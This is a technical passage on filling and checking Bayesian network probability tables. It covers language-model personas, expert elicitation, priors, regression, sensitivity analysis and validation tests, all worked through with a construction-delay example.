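*Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (Rahul and Chowdhury, July 2026) presents a network whose tables came entirely from a language model. The network models whether people in India with diabetes intend to consult a doctor of Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. It has eight variables, and filling the 86 rows of its tables takes 99 independent probabilities. The researchers took the graph from psychological theories of health behaviour and had Gemini 2.5 Flash invent 100 customers, such as a 48-year-old housewife from Uttar Pradesh.

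Each invented customer answered one question per row. For each entry, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest 10% of the answers, averaged the rest, and rescaled the row to sum to 1. With one further call to create the customers, this took

1 + 100 × 86 = 8,601 calls

and about two hours, at a cost of roughly $6.

The researchers then drew 100,000 artificial cases from the finished network and re-estimated the tables from them. They call this refinement, but it adds no information about real customers, because the cases come from the same tables.

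As a check, they derived 11 predictions from the psychological theories, and the network's results matched seven. This is weak support, since the graph came from the same theories and the language model's training data probably covered them. They did not compare the tables with human experts' judgements or with what customers did, and they name the lack of real-world validation as the main limitation.

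### Cost, shared errors and wording

Using language models instead of experts saves a lot of money and time. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 in about 11 minutes for $11, and with Claude Opus 4.1 for $76. At the virtual survey's price per call, 100 personas could fill all four tables of the building project for less than a dollar. However, Rahul and Chowdhury spent more than $200 on some incorrectly configured runs. The low cost also lets a modeller study more scenarios, such as the eight cyber-risk scenarios that had no human panel, and rerun a study when the evidence changes.

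But 100 personas can't be treated as 100 independent experts, because personas on the same model probably share many errors. As with human experts, averaging their answers doesn't remove shared errors. In the repeated ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Discussion made the personas agree without bringing the models much closer together, so close final agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. A firm would learn more from asking several models and comparing their first answers.

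The wording of a question can mislead most of a panel in the same way. The ransomware questionnaire stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. It then asked for the average ransom, meaning the average among victims who pay. Four of the five personas on each model started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who don't pay. The human experts understood the question as intended.

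Discussion made this error worse. The one Claude persona that had read the question correctly saw that its answer was unusually high and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000. When the researchers stated the condition explicitly, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. Reading the stated reasons helps to catch such mistakes, but Claude's written explanations never mentioned the 30%, which the researchers found only in the longer record of the model's reasoning.

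A language model also has no experience of its own to draw on. The building expert remembers projects that nobody wrote about, while a model's answer for row 8 depends on published accounts and whatever the firm puts in the prompt. New evidence in the prompt changes the answers, but not necessarily by the right amount. Lorenz and Fritz had GPT-5.1 repeat a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level, then added a few years of recent measurements. Its median estimate for the year 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. They don't claim that a change of this size was justified, and it seems large for such a short record.

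Before relying on a model, the firm can ask it for the probabilities in the rows with the most records, without supplying those records, and compare the answers with the counts. In row 1, three of 30 projects finished late, so an answer of 0.40 would be a clear warning. This check doesn't cover row 8. A good result for one model doesn't carry over to another, and companies have released newer and stronger models than all those in these studies, so the firm should test the one it intends to use.

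## When are experts better than regression, and how can the two be combined?

A firm that fills its table without a language model must rely on its experts, its records, or both. The main methods have different requirements and fail in different ways.

| | Probability wheel | Marked scale, with or without a formula | Counting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | about 5 minutes per probability, plus preparation | under half a minute per probability, plus preparation | minutes, once the records are clean | the same, plus time to choose and check the equation |
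| Past cases needed | none | none | up to 25 per row for a typical error of 0.10 | fewer per row, if the equation is right |
| Main source of error | the expert's biases | the same biases, rounding, and the formula's assumptions | chance in sparse rows, biased records | an equation of the wrong form, biased records |
| Rows with no cases | the expert reasons from similar cases | the expert or the formula supplies a number | no estimate without a prior | the equation extrapolates from other rows |
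| Rare events | hard to judge below about 0.1 | few marks near 0 and 1 | many shares of exactly zero | better than counting, but coefficients can become infinite |
| Checking by others | they can question the expert again | they can also recalculate the formula | they can recount the records | they can refit the equation |

### A break-even point

Suppose the true probability of finishing late in row 2, where severe weather is the only trouble, is 0.37. An expert whose answer is off by b has a squared error of b². The share of late projects among n cases varies by chance, and its expected squared error is p(1 − p) / n. The two errors are equal when

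n = p(1 − p) / b²

For an expert who is off by 0.10, this is 0.37 × 0.63 / 0.01, or about 23 cases. Only 5.6% of projects belong to row 2, so the firm would need about 416 projects to collect that many. The same calculation for the other rows, with the noisy-OR probabilities as the true ones, gives these results:

| Row | Troubles | True probability | Cases in the row | Projects in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
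| 1 | none | 0.10 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 | weather | 0.37 | 23 | 416 |
| 3 | contractor | 0.28 | 20 | 160 |
| 4 | contractor, weather | 0.50 | 25 | 1,786 |
| 5 | permit | 0.46 | 25 | 115 |
| 6 | permit, weather | 0.62 | 24 | 982 |
| 7 | permit, contractor | 0.57 | 25 | 454 |
| 8 | all three | 0.70 | 21 | 3,500 |

With 60 complete records, counting should beat this expert only in row 1, which has 30 projects. This depends heavily on the expert's error, b, because halving b quadruples the number of cases counting needs to match the expert. In row 2, counting needs 93 cases to match an expert who is off by 0.05, but only six to match one who is off by 0.20.

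The firm doesn't know b, but it can estimate it roughly by comparing the expert's answers with the counts in the rows with the most data. That estimate will probably be too low for row 8, since experts know common situations better than rare ones. The firm can also measure an expert's typical error by asking calibration questions about other firms' projects.

The formula also assumes that the records are unbiased. In the archive that omitted abandoned projects, the share for row 5 was 0.25 when the true probability was 0.40. An expert whose estimate is off by 0.10 will be more accurate than that archive, however many projects the firm adds. Zhou, Fenton and Neil (2014) note that, even with a fixed graph and a very large amount of relevant data, learning methods do not consistently produce accurate tables.

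### What regression changes

A regression equation needs fewer projects because it uses cases from every row. If the logistic equation for the building project has the right form, the break-even point for row 2 is about 290 projects instead of 416, based on the usual large-sample formula for the equation's error. The reduction is modest because only one project in ten has severe weather, and the estimate of the weather coefficient depends mainly on those projects.

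Regression reduces the data needed much more for row 8, where the equation gives a probability of 0.94. If that probability is correct, counting needs about 930 projects to match an expert who is off by 0.10, while regression needs a few dozen.

But suppose the troubles combine by the noisy-OR rule and the true probability in row 8 is 0.70. A logistic equation without interactions would give 0.86 even when fitted to unlimited records, which is 0.16 too high, so an expert who is off by 0.10 would still be better. Regression helps most in sparse rows, but a wrong equation also does the most harm there, and the firm has the fewest cases with which to detect the error.

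### Turning an expert's answer into a prior

The firm can combine an expert's opinion with data in the same row. The imaginary cases that smooth the row's counts can represent that opinion instead of a neutral starting point. Drury and colleagues describe this as a common way to supplement scarce data.

Suppose a second expert, who has worked through some bad winters, gives 0.70 for row 2, and the firm treats this answer as worth ten cases. It then counts as seven late projects and three punctual ones. The archive has four projects in row 2, one of them late, so the combined estimate is

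(7 + 1) / (10 + 4) = 0.57

The result lies between the expert's 0.70 and the archive's 0.25, but closer to the expert's figure because the ten imaginary cases outnumber the four real ones. With 40 real cases and the same share of late projects, the result would be (7 + 10) / (10 + 40) = 0.34.

The number of imaginary cases is the equivalent sample size, and the break-even formula gives its best size. If the expert's error is unrelated to the chance error in the records, the weighted average has the smallest expected squared error when the expert's answer counts as p(1 − p) / b² cases. The answer of an expert who is off by 0.10 in row 2 should therefore count as about 23 cases. With four real cases, the typical error is then 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the expert alone and 0.24 for the records alone. Counting an answer as only ten cases amounts to expecting it to be off by about 0.15.

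For a child with three states, the firm divides the imaginary cases in the proportions the expert gives. If the expert's row is 0.60 for on time, 0.25 for a short delay and 0.15 for a long one, ten cases become 6, 2.5 and 1.5.

### Setting the equivalent sample size

Few experts can say how many cases their opinion is worth, so it is easier to ask them for a range. Suppose the second expert is 90% sure that, over many projects in row 2, the share finishing late would be between 0.45 and 0.90. The question has to be about this long-run share, because a single project is either late or not.

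A 90% range is about 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation s is 0.45 / 3.29 = 0.137. For a beta distribution with average m,

equivalent sample size = m(1 − m) / s² − 1

which gives 0.21 / 0.0187 − 1, or about ten cases.

This calculation is very sensitive to overconfidence. If the expert had given a range of 0.60 to 0.80, the formula would return 56 cases, and the four real projects would lower the estimate only from 0.70 to 0.67. But if this expert's 90% ranges contained the true value for only half of the calibration questions, the firm should treat the range as a 50% range, which is only about 1.35 standard deviations wide. The standard deviation then rises to 0.148, and the expert's answer is worth about nine cases.

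Heckerman describes another method, called imagined future data, in which the interviewer asks for the probability, then asks again after the expert imagines seeing some further cases. If the second expert imagines one more late project in row 2 and moves from 0.70 to 0.73, the opinion is equivalent to nine cases. If the expert moves to 0.75, it is equivalent to five, and few people can reliably distinguish between these two answers.

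Imagining more cases works better. After ten punctual projects in a row, an expert's estimate should fall from 0.70 to 0.23 if the opinion is worth five cases, to 0.35 if it is worth ten, and to 0.47 if it is worth 20. But people often adjust too little from their first answer, so this method can also make an expert's opinion seem worth more cases than it is.

### When expert and data disagree

The gap between the second expert's 0.70 and the archive's 0.25 is no reason to doubt either source, because the archive's figure comes from only four projects. If the expert's opinion is worth ten cases, the probability of at most one late project in four is 12%. The firm can therefore use the combined estimate of 0.57.

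If 10 of 40 projects had been late, the disagreement would be serious, because under the same opinion the probability of seeing ten or fewer is only about 0.5%. The formula still returns an average, 0.34, but the firm should first find out why the sources differ. The expert may have reversed the conditional or be thinking of one memorable storm. The archive may leave out abandoned projects, or site managers may record any week with heavy rain as "severe". If the definitions differ, the two numbers measure different things, and no weighted average of them will be correct.

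An expert's opinion can also have a shape that a single beta distribution doesn't fit. Heckerman's example is a drawing pin that may have come from a magic shop, and so may be heavily weighted towards one side or the other. A builder might likewise believe that severe weather either stops work completely or hardly matters, depending on the type of foundation, but not know which type the firm uses.

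Heckerman represents such beliefs as a mixture of beta distributions. Suppose the builder gives equal weight to two distributions, one with a mean of 0.9 and the other with a mean of 0.1, each equivalent to ten cases. If one of four observed projects is late, the probability of the second distribution rises to about 95%, and the estimate for the row is 0.17. A single prior with a mean of 0.5, also equivalent to ten cases, would give 0.43.

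### Fitting a regression to an expert's answers

Even without records, regression can be fitted to an expert's answers for some rows and then used to fill in the others. *Expert elicitation and its interface with technology* (Low Choy, James and Mengersen, 2009) describes a program, Elicitator, that works this way. For each of several cases, the expert gives a best estimate and a range, which the program turns into a beta distribution with an effective "expert" sample size. The program then fits one equation to all the answers and shows the expert the fitted curve. If the curve doesn't match an answer, the expert can change the answer or reject the equation.

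The fit gives an uncertainty for each coefficient, so the coefficients can serve as a prior when the firm later fits the same equation to its records. The form of the questions still matters. Low Choy and colleagues cite a study in which three ways of questioning ecologists led to very different results.

The modeller also has to choose which rows to ask about. With four questions for the building project, the modeller could ask about row 1 and the three rows with a single trouble. The estimated effect of a permit delay then depends on only two answers, those for rows 1 and 5. A more balanced choice is rows 2, 3, 5 and 8, in which each trouble is present twice and absent twice. The estimated effect of a permit delay is then the average of rows 5 and 8 minus the average of rows 2 and 3, on the log-odds scale. If all the answers are equally imprecise, this estimate has half the variance of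 the first.

The expert who filled in all eight rows makes it possible to try both choices. Fitting a logistic equation without interactions to each set of four answers gives the following:

| Row | Troubles | Expert's own answer | Filled from rows 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Filled from rows 2, 3, 5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.10 | asked | 0.11 |
| 4 | contractor, weather | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
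| 6 | permit, weather | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 7 | permit, contractor | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 8 | all three | 0.85 | 0.89 | asked |

Both sets come close, and the balanced one is slightly closer overall. But it requires the expert to judge row 8, the hardest row, and its four answers can't separate the effect of a permit delay from an interaction between the contractor and the weather.

*Designing elicitation of expert knowledge into conditional probability tables in Bayesian networks* (Alkhairy and Low-Choy, 2017) compared two such designs. The table described how four settings of a program that maps where a species lives affect the quality of its predictions. Each setting had three levels, so the table had 81 rows. The first design was a Taguchi array, which comes from industrial experiments. It had nine rows, and any two levels of different settings occurred together in exactly one of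 them. The second design followed the CPT Calculator, the software for Cain's method, in which the expert is asked about the best and worst rows and about rows that change one setting at a time.

One expert judged 17 rows. For each row, the interviewer first asked for the lowest and highest plausible values, then for the expert's confidence in that range and a best estimate. For each design, a Bayesian regression filled in the whole table from the expert's answers. Nearly 14 of the expert's 17 answers matched the table from the Taguchi design, and nearly 13 matched the one from the CPT Calculator's design. The Taguchi design also gave narrower ranges for the effects of the settings. Using all 17 answers narrowed the Taguchi ranges by a further 25% to 52%.

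A difference of one match, with one expert, is no evidence that either design gives a more accurate table. The test was also easy, because the 17 answers include the nine used to fit the Taguchi equation, which has nine coefficients. The narrower ranges are a better argument for the balanced design, since they follow from how it spreads the questions over the table. Alkhairy and Low-Choy warn that consecutive rows in the balanced design have no continuity, which may make them harder to judge. They suggest starting with the CPT Calculator's rows as a warm-up.

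Alkhairy, Low-Choy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying conditional probability tables in Bayesian networks*, applied the approach to a network about habitat at risk from feral pigs. The experts judged a few scenarios and stated their uncertainty about each. The CPT Calculator fills each remaining row by interpolating between particular answers, whereas this method fits one regression to all of them. Every row therefore has an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. Alkhairy and colleagues report that the Bayesian regression gave more information about interactions in large tables, even with few scenarios. If the experts judge only rows that differ in one parent, however, their answers contain no direct evidence of an interaction, and the estimate depends on the prior. A modeller who suspects an interaction can get direct evidence by including a row in which both parents change.

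### Letting experts set the order and data set the numbers

Experts who don't trust their own numbers can still say whether each parent raises or lowers the probability of the outcome, and the firm can pool any rows whose counts contradict those directions. Feelders and van der Gaag (2012), in *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters with Prior Knowledge about Context-Specific Qualitative Influences*, extend this method to directions that hold only in some circumstances. An expert might say that severe weather makes no difference once a permit delay has closed the site. Rows 7 and 8 must then be equal, so the empty row 8 takes row 7's value of 0.67.

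When a row has no data, the experts' ordering of the probabilities often doesn't determine its value. In Feelders and van der Gaag's worked example, the method gives one such row a probability of 0.4, although anything from 0 to 0.4 would satisfy the experts' statements. The specific value of 0.4 comes from the algorithm, so a modeller should report the whole interval.

The method was tested on cases drawn from two medical networks. With 50 cases from a small brain tumour network, the KL divergence from the true distribution fell from 0.129 to 0.116 when the directions were added. It fell to 0.107 with the further statement that one parent has no effect in certain circumstances. With 50 cases from a yes/no version of the oesophageal cancer network, adding the directions reduced the divergence from 0.525 to 0.504. The gains shrank as the number of cases grew. They are also the most that could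 be expected, because every direction agreed with the network that had produced the data.

In *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012) used real data and took the directions from common knowledge and earlier publications. They trained networks on 1 to 50 cases from each of five data sets. The directions improved accuracy most with fewer than ten cases.

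In one data set, on survival after breast cancer surgery, the assumptions were wrong. The researchers had expected older patients to survive less often, but the records showed high survival among both young and old. Always predicting the most common outcome did better than their network. An expert's statement about the direction of an effect therefore needs as much scrutiny as a number, especially since enforcing a wrong one can pool the rows that contradict it, which hides the evidence against it.

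Orders and priors can also be used together. Feelders and van der Gaag first combine each row's counts with the expert's prior and then pool any rows that are still out of order. In the building project, the only project in row 4 finished on time, so the row's share of late projects is zero, lower than in rows 2 and 3. If the first expert's answers each count as ten cases, row 4 becomes 5 / 11 = 0.45, row 2 becomes 0.29 and row 3 stays at 0.25. The rows are then in the correct order, so no pooling is needed.

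### Different sources for different tables

The tables in a network don't have to come from the same source. All 100 projects in the building archive might record whether the permit was delayed, even though only 60 have complete records. The firm can then estimate the probability of a permit delay from 100 cases, with a standard error of less than 0.05, and have its experts fill in the rare combinations in the child's table. Within that table, row 1 can come mostly from the counts and row 8 entirely from the experts.

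The expert and the archive must use the same definitions wherever their numbers are combined, so the interviewer should read the archive's definition of a permit delay to the expert before asking for any numbers. The firm should also note the source of each number, so that it knows which ones to replace when it has more records.

### Comparisons on the same cases

Few studies have scored elicited and learned tables on the same cases. The closest comparison is *Habitat suitability modelling of rare species using Bayesian networks* (Hamilton, Pollino and Jakeman, 2015), which studied a rare giant freshwater crayfish. Hamilton and colleagues built 18 models with the same structure and filled their tables from expert surveys, field data or both. The models that used data, alone or with expert judgement, were more accurate than those that used experts alone, even though field data were limited.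 It is therefore unsafe to assume that experts always do better when records are scarce. However, the models' predictions had large uncertainties overall.

*Predicting football results using Bayesian nets and other machine learning techniques* (Joseph, Fenton and Neil, 2006) reports a case in which an expert's network did better than learned models. At the start of the 1995–96 season, the expert had built a network to predict whether the London club Tottenham Hotspur would win, draw or lose. The researchers later compared it with four kinds of learned model on the club's 76 league matches over two seasons. When they trained the learned models on earlier matches and tested on later ones, the expert's network was right 59% of the time on average. The learned models were right 30% to 39% of the time, and always predicting the most common result in the training matches was right 38% of the time.

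Most of these tests gave the learned models very few matches to train on. When trained on the whole first season with the expert's choice of variables, two of the four came much closer to the expert's network. Of the 38 matches in the second season, the expert's network predicted 25 correctly, a decision tree 22 and a Bayesian network with a learned graph 21. The other two learned models predicted 13 and 14, about as many as always choosing the most common result, which gave 13. The expert's network also differed from the learned models in its graph, which included variables for the quality of the attack and of the team as a whole that were not in the data, so its advantage can't be attributed to the probabilities in its tables alone.

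A much larger study found the opposite for graphs. Eyre, House and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa*, used records of 11,739 households. They compared a graph drawn by community members, a graph learned from the data, and a graph learned from the data with the community's graph as a starting point. All the tables came from the data. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predictions, was 0.1321 for the community's graph, 0.0851 for the learned graph and 0.0846 for the combination.

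Only the combined network predicted food insecurity better than using the overall rate as the prediction, and the improvement was slight. The comparison gave the two learned graphs an advantage, because the program had found their arrows using data from all the households, including those the researchers then used to test the predictions.

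## Which numbers in the network need the most care?

Experts, counts and regression all leave errors in a table, and the firm has time to correct only a few. Sensitivity analysis, which means changing a number and seeing how much the forecast moves, helps the firm decide which numbers to work on.

### Changing one number

In a one-way sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes one entry, adjusts the rest of its row so it still sums to 1, and recalculates the forecast. For rows with three or more states, the standard adjustment keeps the other entries in proportion, as Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024) explain in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*. If the entry changes from x0 to x, the modeller multiplies each of the others by (1 − x) / (1 − x0). Suppose row 5 is 0.60 for on time, 0.25 for a short delay and 0.15 for a long delay, and the modeller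 raises the long-delay entry to 0.32. The multiplier is 0.68 / 0.85 = 0.8, so the other two entries become 0.48 and 0.20.

An unconditional forecast always follows a straight line as the entry changes. The probability of each complete combination of values is a product of one entry from each table, so no entry can appear in it more than once. Adding up these products gives a constant plus a multiple of the entry. If the firm fills the building table by the noisy-OR rule, for example,

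P(late) = 0.2583 + 0.006 × p8

Noisy-OR gives a p8 of 0.70, while the logistic equation gives 0.94. The overall chance of finishing late is 0.2625 with the first number and 0.2639 with the second, a difference of only 0.0014. But if the firm knows that a project has all three troubles, its forecast is p8 itself, so the choice of formula changes the forecast by 0.24.

The importance of a number therefore depends on the question. These are the effects of raising one entry by 0.10:

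| Entry | Forecast for any project | Forecast given a permit delay | Forecast given all three troubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (no troubles) | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 (permit) | 0.022 | 0.072 | 0 |
| Row 7 (permit, contractor) | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Row 8 (all three) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| Probability of a permit delay | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |

An error of 0.02 in the probability of a permit delay harms the overall forecast more than knowing nothing about row 8 does.

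### Reasoning back from evidence

When the firm works backwards from an outcome to its cause, it divides one probability by another. Each is a straight line in the entry x, so the result is a ratio of two linear functions:

P(cause | evidence) = (a + b × x) / (c + d × x)

Take again the late project that must belong to row 1 or row 2 because only its weather is unrecorded. With p2 at 0.37, the probability that the weather was severe is

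0.0207 / (0.0207 + 0.504 × p1)

This gives 17% if p1 is 0.20, 29% if it is 0.10 and 80% if it is 0.01. The result is most sensitive to p1 when p1 is small, which is why overconfidence about row 1 is so damaging.

The simple form of these functions also saves computing time. Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by one of its constants leaves only three to find, so three runs of the network give the whole curve. In the version of the ALARM network that Coupé and colleagues used, only three of the 571 free numbers could affect their chosen forecast before they entered any evidence, but 54 could once they entered a typical patient's details. In a network for children with a heart defect, the count rose from 151 to 491 out of 807. A modeller who tests a network without entering evidence can therefore miss most of the numbers that matter in use.

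### Rough answers first

Coupé and colleagues propose using sensitivity analysis to decide how much effort to spend on each number. The experts first give a quick estimate for every entry, for example on a marked scale, and a range in which they think the true value lies. The modeller varies each entry over its range and records the effect on several forecasts, with and without evidence. An entry gets further work only if its effect is large, better information is available, and the improvement is worth the effort.

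For those entries, the modeller can use the probability wheel, a panel or new data. The modeller then has to repeat the analysis, because refining some numbers can change the importance of others. The work stops when the network performs well enough, when more accuracy would cost too much, or when nobody knows enough to improve the numbers.

The width of the experts' range for an entry matters as much as the forecast's sensitivity to that entry. In the paper's invented medical example, the forecast is the probability that a cancer patient falls into a coma. It is four times as sensitive to the chance that a spreading cancer raises blood calcium as to the chance that the cancer reaches the brain. But the experts put the calcium entry between 0.75 and 0.85 and the brain entry between 0.05 and 0.50. Over these ranges, the calcium entry changes the forecast by 0.012 and the brain entry changes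 it by 0.014, so the brain entry deserves slightly more attention.

The building firm might start with these ranges:

| Row | Plausible range | Movement in the overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.065 |
| 8 | 0.40 to 0.95 | 0.003 |

It could refine row 1 with its 30 recorded projects, spend five minutes on row 5 with the wheel, and leave row 8 alone. If it also wants to use the network to decide whether to continue troubled projects, row 8 becomes the highest priority.

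The procedure relies on the experts knowing how unsure they are. If an overconfident expert gives a narrow range for a badly wrong number, the modeller will give that number too little attention, so Coupé and colleagues ask for deliberately wide ranges. When they published the procedure, they had tried it only in a preliminary experiment, so the case for it rests mainly on its logic.

### How precise do the numbers have to be?

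Many people who build Bayesian networks believe that rough numbers are good enough. The best-known evidence is an experiment reported in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996). A companion paper, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996), summarises the experiment and tries to explain the result.

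The researchers added random noise to the probabilities in three networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables. They converted each probability to log-odds (base 10), added noise with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3, and converted it back. Even at the lowest level, an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which turns 0.80 into 0.98 or 0.29. They added noise separately to the strengths of the causes, the leaks and the prior probabilities of the diseases, making ten versions of each network for each type of probability and noise level. With the three originals, this gave 273 networks, which they ran 291,200 times on simulated patients.

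They scored each network by the average probability it gave to the true status of each disease, present or absent. With all the test results entered, the networks without added noise averaged 0.978. Even massive noise lowered the score only modestly, and noise in the strengths of the causes lowered it most.

Henrion and colleagues point out that plentiful evidence often pushes the probability of a diagnosis close to 0 or 1, where noise has little effect. Errors can also cancel out in the score. Suppose the correct probability is 0.7, and a noisy network gives 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half. Its average score is 0.58, the same as for a network that always gives 0.7. Under the Brier score, however, the noisy network's average squared error is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the accurate one, a difference that would matter to a firm that has to set aside money for late projects.

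In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) argue that differences in sensitivity may be valid only while the noisy values cluster around a single peak. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1 or more, most values fall near 0 and 1, and all three noise levels in the 1996 experiment were in this range.

In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024) repeated the test on Hepar II, a network of 70 variables that covers 11 liver diseases. The average probability of the correct diagnosis rose with the noise, probably because the noise made rare diseases look more common. However, the order of the most likely diseases changed in individual patients.

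They therefore counted correct diagnoses instead, testing Hepar II on 699 real patient records, along with seven smaller networks learned from public medical data. Accuracy fell in all eight networks as noise increased. They conclude that noise with a standard deviation below about 0.2 does little harm. Noise of that size typically turns 0.40 into 0.30 or 0.51, so it resembles the error of a reasonably good expert. The conclusion is partly a guess, because they describe testing noise levels 0.5 apart.

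Oniśko and Druzdzel also found that overconfident noise, which makes large probabilities larger and small ones smaller, did much less harm than underconfident noise. Their method makes this result likely, because in a row of 0.90 and 0.10, overconfident noise can shift each probability by at most 0.10 and never changes which state is more probable. Underconfident noise can shift them much further and reverse the order. The result does not justify overconfidence in a forecast, where an event given a 1% probability may happen 10% of the time.

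### Rounding and zeros

Rounding is a milder form of imprecision, except when it produces zeros. Lecture slides by Druzdzel, *Probability Elicitation for Bayesian Networks*, show what happened to a diagnostic network's accuracy as its probabilities became coarser:

| Rounded to the nearest | Correct diagnoses | Entries equal to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 21.9% | 28% |
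| 1 | 16.1% | 68% |

A zero differs from other errors because multiplying by it always gives zero. If the table says that a disease never produces a certain symptom, the network will rule out the disease in any patient with that symptom, whatever the other tests show. Druzdzel tried replacing every zero with a small positive number and found that its exact size hardly mattered. Oniśko and Druzdzel report that rounding had minimal impact on accuracy. A modeller can therefore round fairly freely but should use zero only for events that are truly impossible.

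These experiments tested the choice of the most likely diagnosis, usually from many findings. They are much less reassuring about forecasts of rare events. The contractor's 0.006 chance of going bankrupt, for example, came from multiplying the probabilities of three steps. If the first should have been 0.2 instead of 0.1, the forecast is half what it should be, and there is no further evidence to correct it. Rounding 0.006 to one decimal place would make it zero. A good ranking can hide such errors, as it did at the software company where Perkusich and colleagues found similar shortlists but very different probabilities.

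### Changing many numbers at once

One-way analysis can make a network look safer than it is, because errors often occur together. If the building expert is too optimistic by 0.10 in every row, the overall forecast is also too low by 0.10. Changing one row at a time would move it by at most about 0.05.

An error in one table can also make an error in another matter more. Row 8 has a weight of 0.006 because the probability of severe weather is 0.1. If that probability were 0.3, the weight would be 0.018, and an error in row 8 would matter three times as much. A two-way analysis, which varies two entries together, can show these effects, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, and the results of varying more than two entries together are hard to interpret.

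Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli instead treat many entries as uncertain at once and calculate how much of the forecast's variance comes from each. They applied this to 55 entries in a network about attitudes to the Covid-19 pandemic, learned from 30,985 survey responses. The ranking by share of variance correlated at only about 0.5 with the ranking by one-way slopes. The entry with the second-steepest slope accounted for only about a ten-thousandth of the variance.

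That result is puzzling because they gave every entry the same variance and assumed independent errors. Under those assumptions, averaging over the other entries leaves a straight line with the same slope as in the one-way analysis, so steeper entries should contribute more variance. Interactions can't explain the low correlation, because it was also low for the measure that excludes them. The stronger reason for analysing all the numbers together is that real entries differ in uncertainty and often share errors.

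A modeller can carry this uncertainty into the forecast by sampling. Suppose each of the building table's eight rows has its noisy-OR value as its average and is worth ten cases. The computer draws a probability for every row from its beta distribution, calculates the forecast, and repeats this thousands of times. If the parents' probabilities are known, the forecasts average 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and about 90% of them lie between 0.18 and 0.37. Row 1 contributes 58% of the variance, row 5 contributes 29%, and row 8 contributes almost none. For a project with all three troubles, the forecasts average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and all of that variation comes from row 8.

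The firm should still use a probability of 0.26 for a decision today, regardless of the spread. The spread shows how far better information could move that number, and so whether that information might be worth collecting. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda, 2026) gives a method for calculating the variance exactly, without sampling. The method runs efficiently on networks whose graphs are not too densely connected, and it can identify the entries whose uncertainty contributes most to the variance.

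Drawing each row separately assumes that the rows' errors are unrelated. If the rows come from a formula, the modeller should instead draw the parameters the expert supplied and compute the rows from them. In the noisy-OR table, for example, a leak that is too low makes all eight rows too low. Drawing the leak and the three strengths, each as if it were based on ten cases, raises the standard deviation of the overall forecast from 0.06 to about 0.09.

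Even then, every draw follows the noisy-OR rule, so the spread does not reflect doubt about the rule itself. The modeller can include that doubt by using noisy-OR for some draws and the logistic equation for the rest, in proportion to how plausible each seems. With equal shares, the forecast for a project with all three troubles would average about 0.82.

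## How can a network be tested before anyone relies on it?

Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers could change a forecast, but not whether the forecast is right. To check that, the firm has to compare the network with something other than its own tables. Some comparisons need only a calculator or a knowledgeable colleague, so the firm can make them before it has recorded any outcomes.

### Checks that need no outcomes

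The easiest checks are for inconsistent numbers: whether every row sums to 1, whether related rows are in the order the experts expect, and whether the overall rate implied by the tables agrees with the rate in the archive.

A network can pass all these checks and still contain a serious mistake. Suppose someone typing in the first expert's table swaps rows 3 and 5, so that an inexperienced contractor alone gives a 0.40 chance of finishing late and a permit delay alone gives 0.25. Every row still sums to 1, and each added trouble still raises the risk. The implied overall rate falls from 25% to 23%, which is closer to the archive's rate of 14 late projects out of 60.

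A scenario test can go further. The modeller describes a situation to someone who has not seen the tables, and that person writes down the answer they expect. Only then does the modeller enter the situation in the network. Suppose the reviewer is a site manager from another office, and the scenario is a project that has finished late for unknown reasons. The reviewer expects a permit delay to be more likely than its usual 30%. On learning that the contractor was inexperienced, the reviewer expects the probability of a permit delay to fall somewhat, because the contractor already offers an explanation. With the correct table, the network gives

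P(permit delay | late) = 0.1410 / 0.2467 = 0.57

P(permit delay | late, inexperienced contractor) = 0.0402 / 0.0787 = 0.51

Both answers match the reviewer's expectations. But the faulty table, with its rows swapped, also passes, giving 0.47 and 0.41. A narrower scenario exposes the error, because the reviewer expects a permit delay alone to be riskier than an inexperienced contractor alone, and the faulty network ranks them in the opposite order.

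The firm therefore needs some scenarios that isolate one or two variables and others that involve the whole network. *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (Pitchforth and Mengersen, 2013) makes the same distinction for extreme conditions, where the right answer is easier to know in advance. The paper's network models how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. If no passengers arrive, the network must give a probability of 1 that the airport processes none. In the building project, setting the probability of every trouble to 0 must return the number in row 1, and setting them all to 1 must return the number in row 8. Any other result means the modeller has connected the tables wrongly.

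A mismatch can also be the reviewer's mistake. Probability theory doesn't require the fall from 0.57 to 0.51. If a permit delay does harm only when the contractor is inexperienced, learning that the contractor is inexperienced makes a permit delay more likely. The modeller should therefore ask for the reviewer's reasons before changing a table.

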